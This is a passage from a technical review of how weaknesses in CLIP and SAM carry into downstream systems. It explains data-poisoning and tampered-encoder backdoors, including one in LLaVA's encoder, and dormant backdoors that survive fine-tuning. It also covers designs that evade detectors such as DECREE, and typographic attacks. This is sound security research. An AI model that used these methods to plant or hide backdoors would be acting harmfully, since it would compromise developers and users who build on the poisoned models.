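|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 47.45 | 43.45 |
| 7 | 8 | 48.26 | 42.95 |
| 14 | 1 | 53.94 | 43.58 |

Altering one frame lowered SAM 3's precision by about 8% on the next 14 frames, and altering fourteen frames lowered it by about 19% on the last frame. The 19% figure is less certain because it comes from only one frame per video. These losses are much smaller than those on altered images, but anyone checking the later frames for tampering would find none.

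## Backdoors in a released encoder and what fine-tuning does to them

Unlike the weaknesses exploited by the attacks described so far, a backdoor is created deliberately. An attacker can slip false captions into the web data on which someone else trains a CLIP model, or alter a finished encoder and offer it for download. Either way, the attacker loses control once developers start building on the encoder, so the backdoor has to survive whatever training they do.

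### False captions in web data

Nobody checks the hundreds of millions of captions in CLIP's training data by hand. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) measured how few false pairs an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. They trained CLIP-type models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web pictures, and mixed in pictures that contained a small chequered square and had captions about an unrelated class. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the square made the model choose the attacker's class about half the time in zero-shot classification. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not measurably fall.

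Making a model misclassify one particular picture, with no trigger, took far fewer poisoned pairs than a backdoor. With three poisoned pairs out of 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the model chose among 1,000 classes. If the same proportions held for the 400 million pairs behind OpenAI's CLIP, an attacker would need about 40,000 pairs for a backdoor and 400 for a single picture.

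Carlini and Terzis also found that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail in a classifier with a new linear head on the same encoder. They did not establish the cause. One possible reason is that the false captions tie the trigger to the text for the target class, which a new head doesn't use. Some systems built on a poisoned CLIP may therefore be unaffected by the backdoor even if their developers never change the encoder.

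An attacker still has to get the pictures into someone's training data, which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed is cheap in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Public sets such as LAION's are lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of the about 400 million pictures in LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains that appear in ten such sets, logged the requests for six months, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

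The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, so the attack needs addresses whose captions already mention the target class. To test the attack without harming anyone, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an OpenCLIP model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's intended wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. These tests show that an attacker can corrupt the model's answer for a chosen picture at this scale. Because neither test used a trigger, they don't show that 1,000 pictures would be enough for a backdoor.

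The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every picture, so that users can discard any that have changed. The maintainers of six of the ten sets adopted it. But this check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. By August 2022, about 183 million pictures in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals, so a strict check would discard nearly half the set.

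Changing a website affects only models trained afterwards. OpenAI's released CLIP weights are fixed, and OpenAI never published their training data, so outsiders can't check it for false image-text pairs.

### A tampered encoder

An attacker who alters the encoder directly has much finer control. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) altered OpenAI's CLIP so that any picture with a white square in the corner gets nearly the same features as a photograph the attacker chose, while other pictures keep roughly their old features. A head trained later will tend to give every picture with the square the same class as the chosen photograph.

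To test this, they built traffic-sign classifiers on the clean and tampered encoders, keeping each encoder frozen and training a new head on clean pictures.

| Measure | Built on clean CLIP | Built on tampered CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 82.36% | 82.14% |
| Pictures with the square assigned to the attacker's class | 5.37% | 99.33% |

A developer who tested the second classifier on ordinary signs would find nothing wrong. The 5.37% is the control rate, which is above zero because some signs belong to the attacker's class anyway and a white square can confuse any classifier. Almost all of the 99.33% is therefore due to the tampering. Few experiments on adversarial images show inheritance this clearly, because few compare the same system built with and without the weakness.

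The attack also depends on how the classifier built on the encoder labels the chosen photograph. In a test on a smaller encoder, Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks. The success rate was 99.73% with the first, 11.64% with the second and 0.23% with the third, because the classifier didn't recognise the second and third as trucks. With all three at once, the rate was 99.24%.

Jia and colleagues stress that the attack threatens only people who get their encoder from an untrusted source. Unofficial copies of CLIP and SAM are common, but comparing a copy with the original publisher's file will reveal any tampering by whoever re-hosted it.

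### Tampered encoders in chat models

A chat model is harder to control than a typical classifier because it uses far more of the encoder's output. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tampered with the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 and with EVA, the encoder used in MiniGPT-4. Their trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They wanted the chat model to describe any picture with this pattern as if it were one chosen picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. They counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main subject of the chosen picture.

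| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 (CLIP) | MiniGPT-4 (EVA) |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation, clean encoder | 25% | 2% |
| BadEncoder | 2% | 99% |
| Liu and Zhang's backdoor | 100% | 99% |

The figures are averages over five image datasets. The top row shows how well the attack works when a pattern of the same strength is used on an untampered encoder, so most of the effect in the bottom row is due to the backdoor.

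BadEncoder worked almost perfectly on classifiers built with CLIP, but not on LLaVA, a chat model built with CLIP. It also made LLaVA's answers about ordinary pictures much worse, which a developer would notice. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP has too little capacity to learn the backdoor and still work normally, whereas EVA, a larger encoder, can do both. Their own backdoor lowered LLaVA's scores on ordinary pictures by only 1.4 points on average.

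The tampered encoder also worked without further preparation in a larger version of LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and its success rate was again 100%. LLaVA's developers keep the image encoder frozen, so one altered file can compromise both sizes. The result may not hold for chat models whose developers also train the image encoder.

False captions seem too imprecise for this kind of control. Liu and Zhang tried two poisoning attacks on CLIP encoders and measured how close the features of triggered pictures came to those of the chosen picture. The average cosine similarity rose by at most about 0.03.

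### What full fine-tuning removes

Many developers train the whole encoder on their own task, and this can erase a backdoor. Some attackers therefore design *dormant* backdoors, which do nothing in the released encoder and become active only after someone fine-tunes it. Testing the released encoder with the trigger would not reveal such a backdoor.

Earlier backdoors were designed for cases where part of the encoder stays frozen or the new task resembles the old one. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) cite the Latent Backdoor of 2019, whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when all layers were trainable. They then compared four older attacks with their new one, fine-tuning the whole model on clean pictures each time. The two tasks were sorting aerial pictures into 45 kinds of scene, where the attacker's class was "parking lot", and telling whether a tissue sample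 contained a tumour, where it was "no tumour". The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures that the fine-tuned model assigned to the attacker's class. It omits one of the older attacks, NeuBA, which is designed to cause any wrong answer rather than a chosen one.

| Attack | Aerial, ResNet-50 | Aerial, CLIP | Tissue, ResNet-50 | Tissue, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with no backdoor | about 2 | about 2 | about 50 | about 50 |
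| Latent Backdoor | 2.26 | 1.88 | 50.66 | 49.39 |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 12.30 | 2.10 | 97.33 | 53.10 |
| FAB | 22.40 | 2.01 | 97.42 | 59.88 |
| Jin and colleagues' attack | 87.05 | 60.41 | 97.78 | 73.30 |

This measure also counts pictures that already belong to the attacker's class, so the top row estimates their share from the number of classes, and the other rows need to be compared with it. On CLIP and aerial pictures, the three older attacks in the table had no effect left. Jin and colleagues say that older attacks often drop to between 1% and 3%, which fits CLIP here but not ResNet-50, where two of them kept some effect.

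Jin and colleagues' figure of "up to 97%" comes from ResNet-50 on tissue samples, where two older attacks did equally well. Their attack has a clearer advantage over them on aerial pictures and on CLIP. Its score of 73.30% on tissue samples with CLIP means the trigger made the model miss the tumour in roughly 47% of the samples that had one, assuming it didn't change how healthy samples were classified.

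The drop in FAB's success rate after fine-tuning may also overstate how much fine-tuning removed. Before fine-tuning, the success rate on CLIP and aerial pictures was 99.96%, but that model's accuracy on clean aerial pictures was only 2.11%, about what it would score if it answered "parking lot" every time. The trigger may therefore not have caused the 99.96% success rate.

CLIP was harder to compromise than ResNet-50, and its results varied more. On aerial pictures, the 95% confidence interval over five runs was 15 percentage points either side of the average for CLIP and under 2 for ResNet-50. Jin and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning shifts CLIP's features more, but their other figures don't obviously support this. After fine-tuning on aerial pictures, CLIP's ImageNet score fell from 85.64% to 85.20%, while ResNet-50's fell from 75.58% to 28.96%. These tests used a version of CLIP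 that someone had already fine-tuned to classify ImageNet, not the one OpenAI released.

### The attacker has to guess the task

Jin and colleagues' attacker needs some pictures from the kind of task the victim will have, and must know that the target class will be among the victim's classes. The pictures need not match the victim's exactly. The researchers prepared a backdoor with one collection of aerial pictures and fine-tuned the encoder on another that also included parking lots. The trigger then changed the answer to "parking lot" on 49% of pictures of other scenes with CLIP, and on 87% with ResNet-50.

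The attack failed when the victim's data differed more from the data the attacker had prepared for. In a test with a smaller network, the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers. When the victim also trained on house numbers, the trigger changed the answer on 45.22% of pictures of other digits. When the victim trained on handwritten digits, it changed only 0.04%, even though the ten classes were the same. An attacker who released a CLIP doctored this way could therefore expect to compromise some of its users, but not everyone who fine-tunes it.

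Clean training pictures don't contain the trigger, so fine-tuning never directly corrects the model's response to it. Jin and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better when the tampered encoder was already accurate on the victim's task. They think the harmful behaviour then relies on the same features as the task, which fine-tuning preserves, but they haven't established the mechanism. In another test, the attack's success rate fell from 99.65% to zero when the victim's training data included clean, correctly labelled versions of all the pictures the attacker had used.

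Full fine-tuning seems to protect better against perturbations than against a backdoor designed to survive it. Pulfer and colleagues' perturbations largely failed on fully fine-tuned DINOv2, but Jin and colleagues' trigger still changed about 40% of the answers it could change on such models, for both aerial pictures and tissue samples. The tasks and measures differ, so this comparison is rough.

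LoRA gave no extra protection in the one reported run. The attack's success rate was 54.98%, compared with 54.10% after full fine-tuning of the same kind of network.

### Finding a trigger nobody has seen

Someone checking an encoder for backdoors doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so many detectors try to reconstruct it. Neural Cleanse, an early method for classifiers, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign pictures to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

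Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor when it is applied to a classifier built on a tampered encoder. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested it on three classifiers that shared an encoder whose backdoor targeted the digit one in house numbers. The house-number classifier scored 2.18, above the alarm level of 2. The classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs scored only 1.23 and 1.49, because neither had a class for the digit one.

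Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, examines the encoder without using any classes. It works because a backdoored encoder produces similar embeddings for all pictures that contain the trigger. In one of their examples, the average cosine similarity between picture embeddings was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

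DECREE searches for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which gives the fraction of each pixel that the pattern replaces. With $E$ for the encoder and $x_p$ and $x_q$ for any two pictures, it solves

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t, \qquad \min_{m,\,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{so that}\quad \underset{p,\,q}{\text{average}}\ \cos\big(E(x'_p),\,E(x'_q)\big) > \beta$$

where $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the total amount of picture replaced and $\beta$ is a similarity close to 1. If replacing less than 10% of the picture is enough, DECREE reports a backdoor. The white square that Jia and colleagues used on CLIP is 50 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, which is about 5% of the area.

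Feng and colleagues assumed a fixed trigger that works on pictures of every class other than the target. DECREE is much less reliable against an attacker who has planned for it. In Liu and Zhang's tests, it detected both encoders backdoored with BadEncoder. They also tested it on CLIP and EVA encoders with their own backdoor, which they designed to evade such searches. The triggers DECREE found covered 22% of the picture for CLIP and 50% for EVA, so large that it classified both encoders as clean.

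Searching for a small trigger can also raise false alarms. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIP-Inspector* that the search may find an ordinary universal perturbation instead of a planted trigger. This matters especially for CLIP because Huang and colleagues found universal perturbations that work on many clean CLIP encoders.

For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint pattern over the whole picture, with its strength limited to 4/255. It then checks whether one class is far easier to reach than the rest, so a weakness that affects all classes about equally should not be flagged. Jindal and colleagues tested it on 50 CLIP models, and it judged 47 correctly. They designed it for models whose backdoor is in a small added network that adjusts CLIP's captions, where a scan of the encoder would find nothing.

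The method needs 1,000 unrelated pictures, the model's weights and a list of classes the attacker might have targeted. A customer who can only send pictures to an online service can't use it. The method also won't find a backdoor aimed at a class that isn't on the list.

### Removing a dormant backdoor

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against their attack on the aerial task. Without a defence, the attack's success rate after fine-tuning was 87% on ResNet-50 and 60% on CLIP.

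| Defence | What it does | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each class | ResNet-50 | Flagged one of five fine-tuned models, but suspected the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Reconstructs a trigger for the encoder | ResNet-50 | Flagged none |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes rarely active parts | ResNet-50 | 60% success after fine-tuning |
| MIMIC | Retrains with a reference encoder | ResNet-50 | Under 4% success at first, 7% to 47% after more fine-tuning |
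| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggers and retrains | ResNet-50 | 81.5% success after more fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects suspicious pictures | Both | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean pictures |
| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs a trigger for each class and retrains | CLIP | Flagged all five models and cut success to 2.15% |

MIMIC shows that testing a model straight after a repair can mislead. The backdoor seemed to be gone, but it partly returned when the developer trained the model further on clean pictures. Similarly, pruning a model that had already been fine-tuned lowered the attack's success rate to 20% but also reduced accuracy by about 30 points. When more training restored the accuracy, the success rate rose to 48%.

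CLIP-Inspector was the only defence that both detected the backdoor and repaired the model. After the repair, the attack success rate was 2.15%, which is what a clean model would score on 45 classes, and accuracy stayed at 95.07%. The comparison was uneven, however, because five of the six other defences were tested only on ResNet-50, where the backdoor was stronger. Jin and colleagues don't report whether CLIP-Inspector's repair lasts through further fine-tuning, which is where the other repairs failed, or how often CLIP-Inspector wrongly flags clean models in this setting.

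A user without access to the weights can try to clean each picture instead. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) covers one part of a picture at a time and measures how far CLIP's features move. Where they move far, SAM outlines the region, and a program paints over it if removing it changes CLIP's output enough. In the best case, this cut the attack's success rate to 1.05%. The method suits triggers that occupy a small area, and it makes the system depend on SAM as well as CLIP.

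### Backdoors in Segment Anything

SAM doesn't name objects, so a backdoor in it has to corrupt the mask instead of the label. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes BadSAM, an early demonstration from the year SAM was released. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapts three kinds of segmentation backdoor to SAM and reports high success rates for all three on LabPicsV1, a collection of laboratory photographs.

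These experiments show that SAM can carry a backdoor, but not that systems built on it would keep the backdoor. A next test would be to fine-tune a tampered SAM on medical scans and then try the trigger. The result would probably depend on which part of the model contains the backdoor. Systems that reuse the image encoder unchanged would likely keep a backdoor in its features, while a backdoor in the mask decoder would disappear from any system whose developer trains a new decoder from scratch.

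### Cases outside the laboratory

There appears to be no public report of a deliberate backdoor in a widely used CLIP or SAM checkpoint. There is one accidental case, which Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. They found a backdoor in Conceptual Captions, the dataset Carlini and Terzis had used for their experiments, and a popular model released by OpenCLIP had learned it.

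Huang and colleagues found the backdoor by examining the training data instead of the finished model. Poisoned examples lie in far sparser regions of a CLIP model's feature space than clean ones, so a standard outlier test detects them. Cleaning a set of 3 million pairs took less than 15 minutes on four GPUs. Anyone can run this check on LAION's public data, but outsiders can't run it on the private data used to train OpenAI's CLIP.

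Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains to poison training data. In Conceptual Captions, they found one domain whose new owner had replaced the original pictures, but only with advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M. Their search would not have caught an attacker who had owned a website from the start or who tampered with a checkpoint directly. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that popular checkpoints are clean, especially since DECREE failed to detect the backdoors made by Liu and Zhang and by Jin and colleagues.

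## CLIP's everyday errors in the models that use it

CLIP also makes mistakes without an attacker. It may label an object with a word written beside it, give two clearly different pictures almost identical features, or ignore the word "no" in a caption. A system built on CLIP may repeat these errors on ordinary pictures. It may also make similar errors that don't come from CLIP, because its other parts often learned from similar web data and language models have weaknesses too.

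### Written words that override objects

In March 2021, two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI described single units inside the network that respond to an idea in any form. One unit responds to photographs of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, and OpenAI used dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwriting often works too, so the attack needs only pen and paper. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the effect in both zero-shot classification and linear classifiers trained on CLIP's features, so replacing CLIP's text-based head with a trained one does not remove the problem.

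*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how much written words mislead CLIP models, using 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The model had to choose between the object's name and the written word, such as "clock" and "taxi". OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder for 336-pixel images chose correctly 99.22% of the time when the word was covered and 33.85% of the time when it was visible, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the visible word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average.

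The likely cause is that CLIP learned to read. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign, so reading helps CLIP match captions to pictures. Westerhoff and colleagues' results for two small models trained on versions of the DataComp collection fit this explanation. More training made the models better at recognising objects but also more easily misled by words. The model trained on 128 million examples scored about 90% with or without a visible word, while the model trained on 13 billion scored 98.88% with the word covered and 79.33% with it visible.

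The choice of training pictures matters too. Six models with the same architecture, trained for the same length of time on differently filtered versions of one pool of web data, scored from 71% to 92% with the word visible. OpenAI's models did worse than other CLIP-type models at every size. The reason is unknown because OpenAI's training data is private.

Westerhoff and colleagues then gave the photographs to chat models. All the LLaVA models they tested use OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder.

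| Model | Accuracy with word covered | Accuracy with word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's encoder, used as CLIP | 99.22 | 33.85 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.50 | 58.43 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.24 | 58.05 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 |

The written word lowered the scores of the two smaller LLaVA models by about 40 points, a drop that Westerhoff and colleagues attribute to the encoder. The largest, with 34 billion parameters, lost only 14 points, and they conclude that a bigger language model can make up for a weak encoder. That is plausible, but the largest model also uses a language model from a different family, so size may not fully explain the difference. Among the Gemma models, the 12-billion-parameter version did worse than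 the 4-billion one.

Gemma 3's results are evidence against the idea that these errors come mainly from the encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the SigLIP models trained by Google scored between 81% and 90% when tested alone, but two of the three Gemma 3 models, which use a SigLIP encoder, scored below 60%. Writing in an image can therefore mislead a chat model much more easily than its type of encoder would suggest. Telling the models not to let typographic attacks fool them made almost no difference.

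### Image pairs that CLIP barely tells apart

CLIP's training only requires features that distinguish a picture's caption from the others in the batch. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" fits the picture whichever way the dog is facing, so training does little to make CLIP record the direction. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for details that CLIP misses in this way and tested whether chat models miss them too.

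*Eyes Wide Shut?* searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures whose features are almost identical in CLIP but not in DINOv2, which learned from images alone. It kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The paper's test, MMVP, uses 150 of these *CLIP-blind pairs*, with a simple question about each difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The question is asked about each picture separately, for a total of 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing scores 25%.

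People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. GPT-4V, OpenAI's best chat model with vision in 2023, got 38.7% of the pairs right, and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%. Swapping the answer options changed GPT-4V's score by less than two points, so a preference for the first or second option does not explain the errors.

With GPT-4's help, Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds:

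- the direction an object faces
- whether a particular feature is present
- an object's state, such as whether a flag is blowing in the wind
- the number of objects
- their positions relative to one another
- colour and appearance
- physical structure
- text in the picture
- the camera's viewpoint

They then wrote 15 tests of each kind for CLIP itself, in which it had to match two pictures with two captions. OpenAI's two ViT-L/14 encoders scored 19.3% and 20.0%, and the best of ten CLIP-type models scored 39.3%. Larger models did clearly better only on colour and an object's state.

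CLIP can score below 25% because it chooses the same caption for two pictures when their features are nearly the same. It then always gets one picture right and the other wrong, so it earns no credit for the pair.

Tong and colleagues correlated CLIP's scores across the kinds of difference with each chat model's scores. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, which both contain CLIP-type encoders. The researchers interpret this to mean that CLIP's weaknesses pass to the chat models.

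The correlations are weak evidence that these models' errors come from CLIP. Google's Bard and Gemini had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, although Google has not said that either contains CLIP. Counting objects may be harder than naming colours for any model. Each correlation is based on only nine points, so a measured value of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. GPT-4V's much lower correlation, 0.31, is uncertain for the same reason.

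### Details that CLIP records but does not use

*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) gives a more direct reason to doubt that the encoder loses these details. It compares CLIP with three chat models that use CLIP's 336-pixel encoder and were trained with the encoder's weights frozen.

The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right. In the left-right test, the pictures differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another.

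| Model | MMVP | Left or right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 36.0 | 93.2 |
| Phi-3-V, 3.8B | 30.7 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA-3-V, 8B | 50.0 | 96.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |

CLIP scored close to zero on left-right pairs, but a chat model with exactly the same encoder got almost every pair right, so the encoder must record the positions. Li and colleagues scored the chat models by the probability each model assigned to "yes" when asked whether a caption fits a picture, so their MMVP scores are not comparable with those of Tong and colleagues.

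The main difference is which features a model uses. CLIP compares a caption with the class token, its summary of the whole picture, while LLaVA passes the features of all 576 patches to its language model. Li and colleagues' own copy of LLaVA, trained with LoRA, had a left-right score of 68.9%, but a version they trained on the class token alone scored 8.7%. Tong and colleagues also selected their pairs by comparing class tokens, so a CLIP-blind pair may still have clearly different patch features.

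Giving the model a question along with the picture also helps. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA into an encoder that, like CLIP, compares one list of numbers for the picture with one for the caption. It got 95.1% of left-right pairs right when the picture came with a question about position, and none without the question. Fine-tuning CLIP's other parts on LLaVA's training data did not help, even when the data included wrong captions with "left" and "right" swapped.

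These results mostly concern position. On MMVP, the best of the three chat models still failed half the pairs. The encoder may lose some details, or the language models may fail to use them. *Img-Diff (2024)* suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least some errors. Fine-tuning chat models on questions about how two similar pictures differ raised their MMVP scores substantially, and one 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4V.

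More recent chat models do much better on MMVP. *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Averaged over the nine kinds of difference, GPT-4o got 70.95% of pairs right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.42% and Claude Opus 4.1 69.32%. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B was best with 84.18%, and xAI's Grok 4 was worst with 39.67%. MMVP has been public since January 2024, so some of these models may have been trained on its questions. The companies have since released newer models.

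The models' errors also only partly match CLIP's. They did worst on relative position, averaging 52%, and OpenAI's CLIP encoders are weak there too. But the 11 models did best on whether a particular feature is present, averaging 80%, while the two CLIP encoders scored only 13% and 20%.

### Negation and word order

A user who searches for "a beach with no people" may get pictures of crowded beaches. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) studies such failures with a test called NegBench. In one task, a model chooses among four captions that state what a picture does or does not contain. On photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, OpenAI's CLIP chose correctly 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

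On another collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption named something in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it said something was absent. For example, if a photograph shows a dog and no cat, the caption "This image does not include a cat" is correct, and "This image does not include a dog" is wrong. A model that ignores "not" will prefer the wrong caption because it mentions the dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder gives "a dog" and "not a dog" overlapping features.

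They trace the problem to the training data, since people rarely write captions about what a picture lacks. CLIP also has trouble with word order, because a training batch seldom contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so CLIP can usually find the right caption from the words alone. On Winoground, a test made of such pairs, Li and colleagues found that CLIP got 27.8% right, barely better than guessing. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image encoder, got 39.8%.

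These errors are hard to remove, as two descendants of CLIP show. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned with scrambled captions as wrong answers, to make it sensitive to word order. ConCLIP is a version fine-tuned on negated captions. Neither did better than the original CLIP on the four-caption task. ConCLIP learned to separate negated captions from ordinary ones, but it gave nearly all negated captions the same features, so it could barely tell "no dog" from "no car". Alhamoud and colleagues think it had learned the single sentence template in its training data instead of negation in general.

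They had more success with about 30 million new captions that mention absent objects in varied ways, and with multiple-choice examples. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on COCO.

| Further training | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary captions | 34.7 | 28.9 |
| Captions with negation | 47.3 | 40.4 |
| The same plus multiple-choice examples | 54.4 | 56.2 |

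Training on the ordinary captions for the same pictures barely improved the score or made it worse, so the gain comes from the negation. But even the best model got over 40% of the questions wrong. Adding the multiple-choice examples to the negated captions also made CLIP slightly worse at ordinary image search.

*Bi-MCQ (2026)* argues that the cause lies in how these models compare images with text, not just in a lack of examples. It cites Alhamoud and colleagues' results in support, although they attribute the problem to the training data. The table is consistent with both explanations. Better data helped a good deal, and the multiple-choice examples, which also changed the training objective, helped further.

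Larger CLIP-type models and newer ones such as SigLIP did no better. BioMedCLIP and CONCH, two medical models also trained to match images with text, did 15.8% and 33.2% worse on chest X-rays when the question involved a negated finding. These results point to the shared training method as the source of the weakness, since Alhamoud and colleagues do not show that either model contains CLIP's weights. CONCH's result is hard to interpret because its developers built it for microscope images of tissue.

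Chat models make errors with negation too. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that accuracy dropped substantially when the questions contained a negation. Scores first fell and then rose as model size increased. LLaVA and similar models don't use CLIP's text encoder, so their trouble with negated questions probably comes from the language model.

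### Backgrounds and other misleading cues

Most photographs of polar bears show snow, so a model can learn to recognise the snow instead of the bear. CounterAnimal, a 2024 test, checks whether CLIP does this. *SwordBench (2026)* describes the test as having photographs of 45 kinds of animal in two groups, one with common backgrounds and one with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning? (2025)* reports that every CLIP model from the original test does worse on the uncommon backgrounds, by more than 5 percentage points. The background does not explain all of this, because two of the models still had gaps of about 10 and 6 points after a program masked it out. *Concept Regions Matter (2025)* reaches a similar conclusion by covering different parts of each picture and measuring how CLIP's answer changes. It attributes much of the drop to unusual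 viewpoints, the animals' size in the picture and confusion between similar species. For example, a polar bear photographed on grass may also be further away or turned from the camera.

*From What to How (2025)* traced CLIP's confident predictions to individual components of the network and found over 220 cases in which CLIP answered for the wrong reason. CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than the linear classifiers in the comparison, but it did much worse with writing in the picture and with ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

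These tests cover CLIP-type models, not the systems built on them, so they don't show how much of the habit passes on. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning (2024)* gives a reason to check. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The paper traces predictions back to parts of the input and finds that models trained without labels, including foundation models, are often right for the wrong reasons. A developer may not notice, because such a model passes ordinary tests. For example, if one hospital stamps its X-rays and treats sicker patients, a classifier could score well by detecting the stamp, then fail at another hospital.

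### When bias survives further training

OpenAI's 2021 analysis also found harmful associations in CLIP. One unit linked the Middle East with terrorism, and another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI said such biases would probably remain whether people fine-tuned CLIP or used it as released, but it did not test this.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested the general question, mostly with ResNet-18, a small network. They begin with a linear classifier that has weights $w$ from earlier training. Each new example $x_i$, with label $y_i$ equal to 0 or 1, changes the weights by

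$$-\eta\,\big(\sigma(w\cdot x_i) - y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Every change is a multiple of a training example. If a biased direction $v$ is at right angles to all the new examples, no change affects $w\cdot v$, and the bias stays exactly as it was.

For example, suppose $w = (2, 3)$ and the second input measures how yellow the corner of a picture is. If no new training picture has a yellow corner, the second input is always zero during training. Training can then change the 2 but not the 3, so the finished classifier will still react to a yellow corner.

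Salman and colleagues then planted this bias in a real network. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained a network on them, and adapted it to new tasks whose pictures had no squares. Adding the square to those pictures afterwards caused more errors than it did in networks first trained without squares. The effect was strong when they froze the encoder and trained only a new head, and weaker after full fine-tuning. It did not depend on how many dog pictures had carried the square.

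Next, they also added squares to the new training pictures, evenly across all classes, so that a square did not predict the class. Full fine-tuning then removed the bias, but training only a new head did not. A frozen encoder may represent the square and the dog so similarly that no linear head can use one and ignore the other.

Natural biases carried over in much the same way. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell young faces from old ones, using photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. They then adapted it with photographs of women only, half of them young and half old. Even after full fine-tuning, the network was more likely to call a man old. With a frozen encoder, the bias remained even when the new photographs included equal numbers of young and old men and women.

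The last test used ordinary ImageNet networks with no added bias. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and networks trained on it associate yellow circles with that class. After the networks were adapted to CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, a yellow circle still shifted their predictions, whether the encoder was frozen or the whole network was fine-tuned. The circle had little effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Because the test compares networks with and without ImageNet training, it gives the clearest evidence of inheritance for any error described here that was not deliberately added, but it did not involve CLIP.

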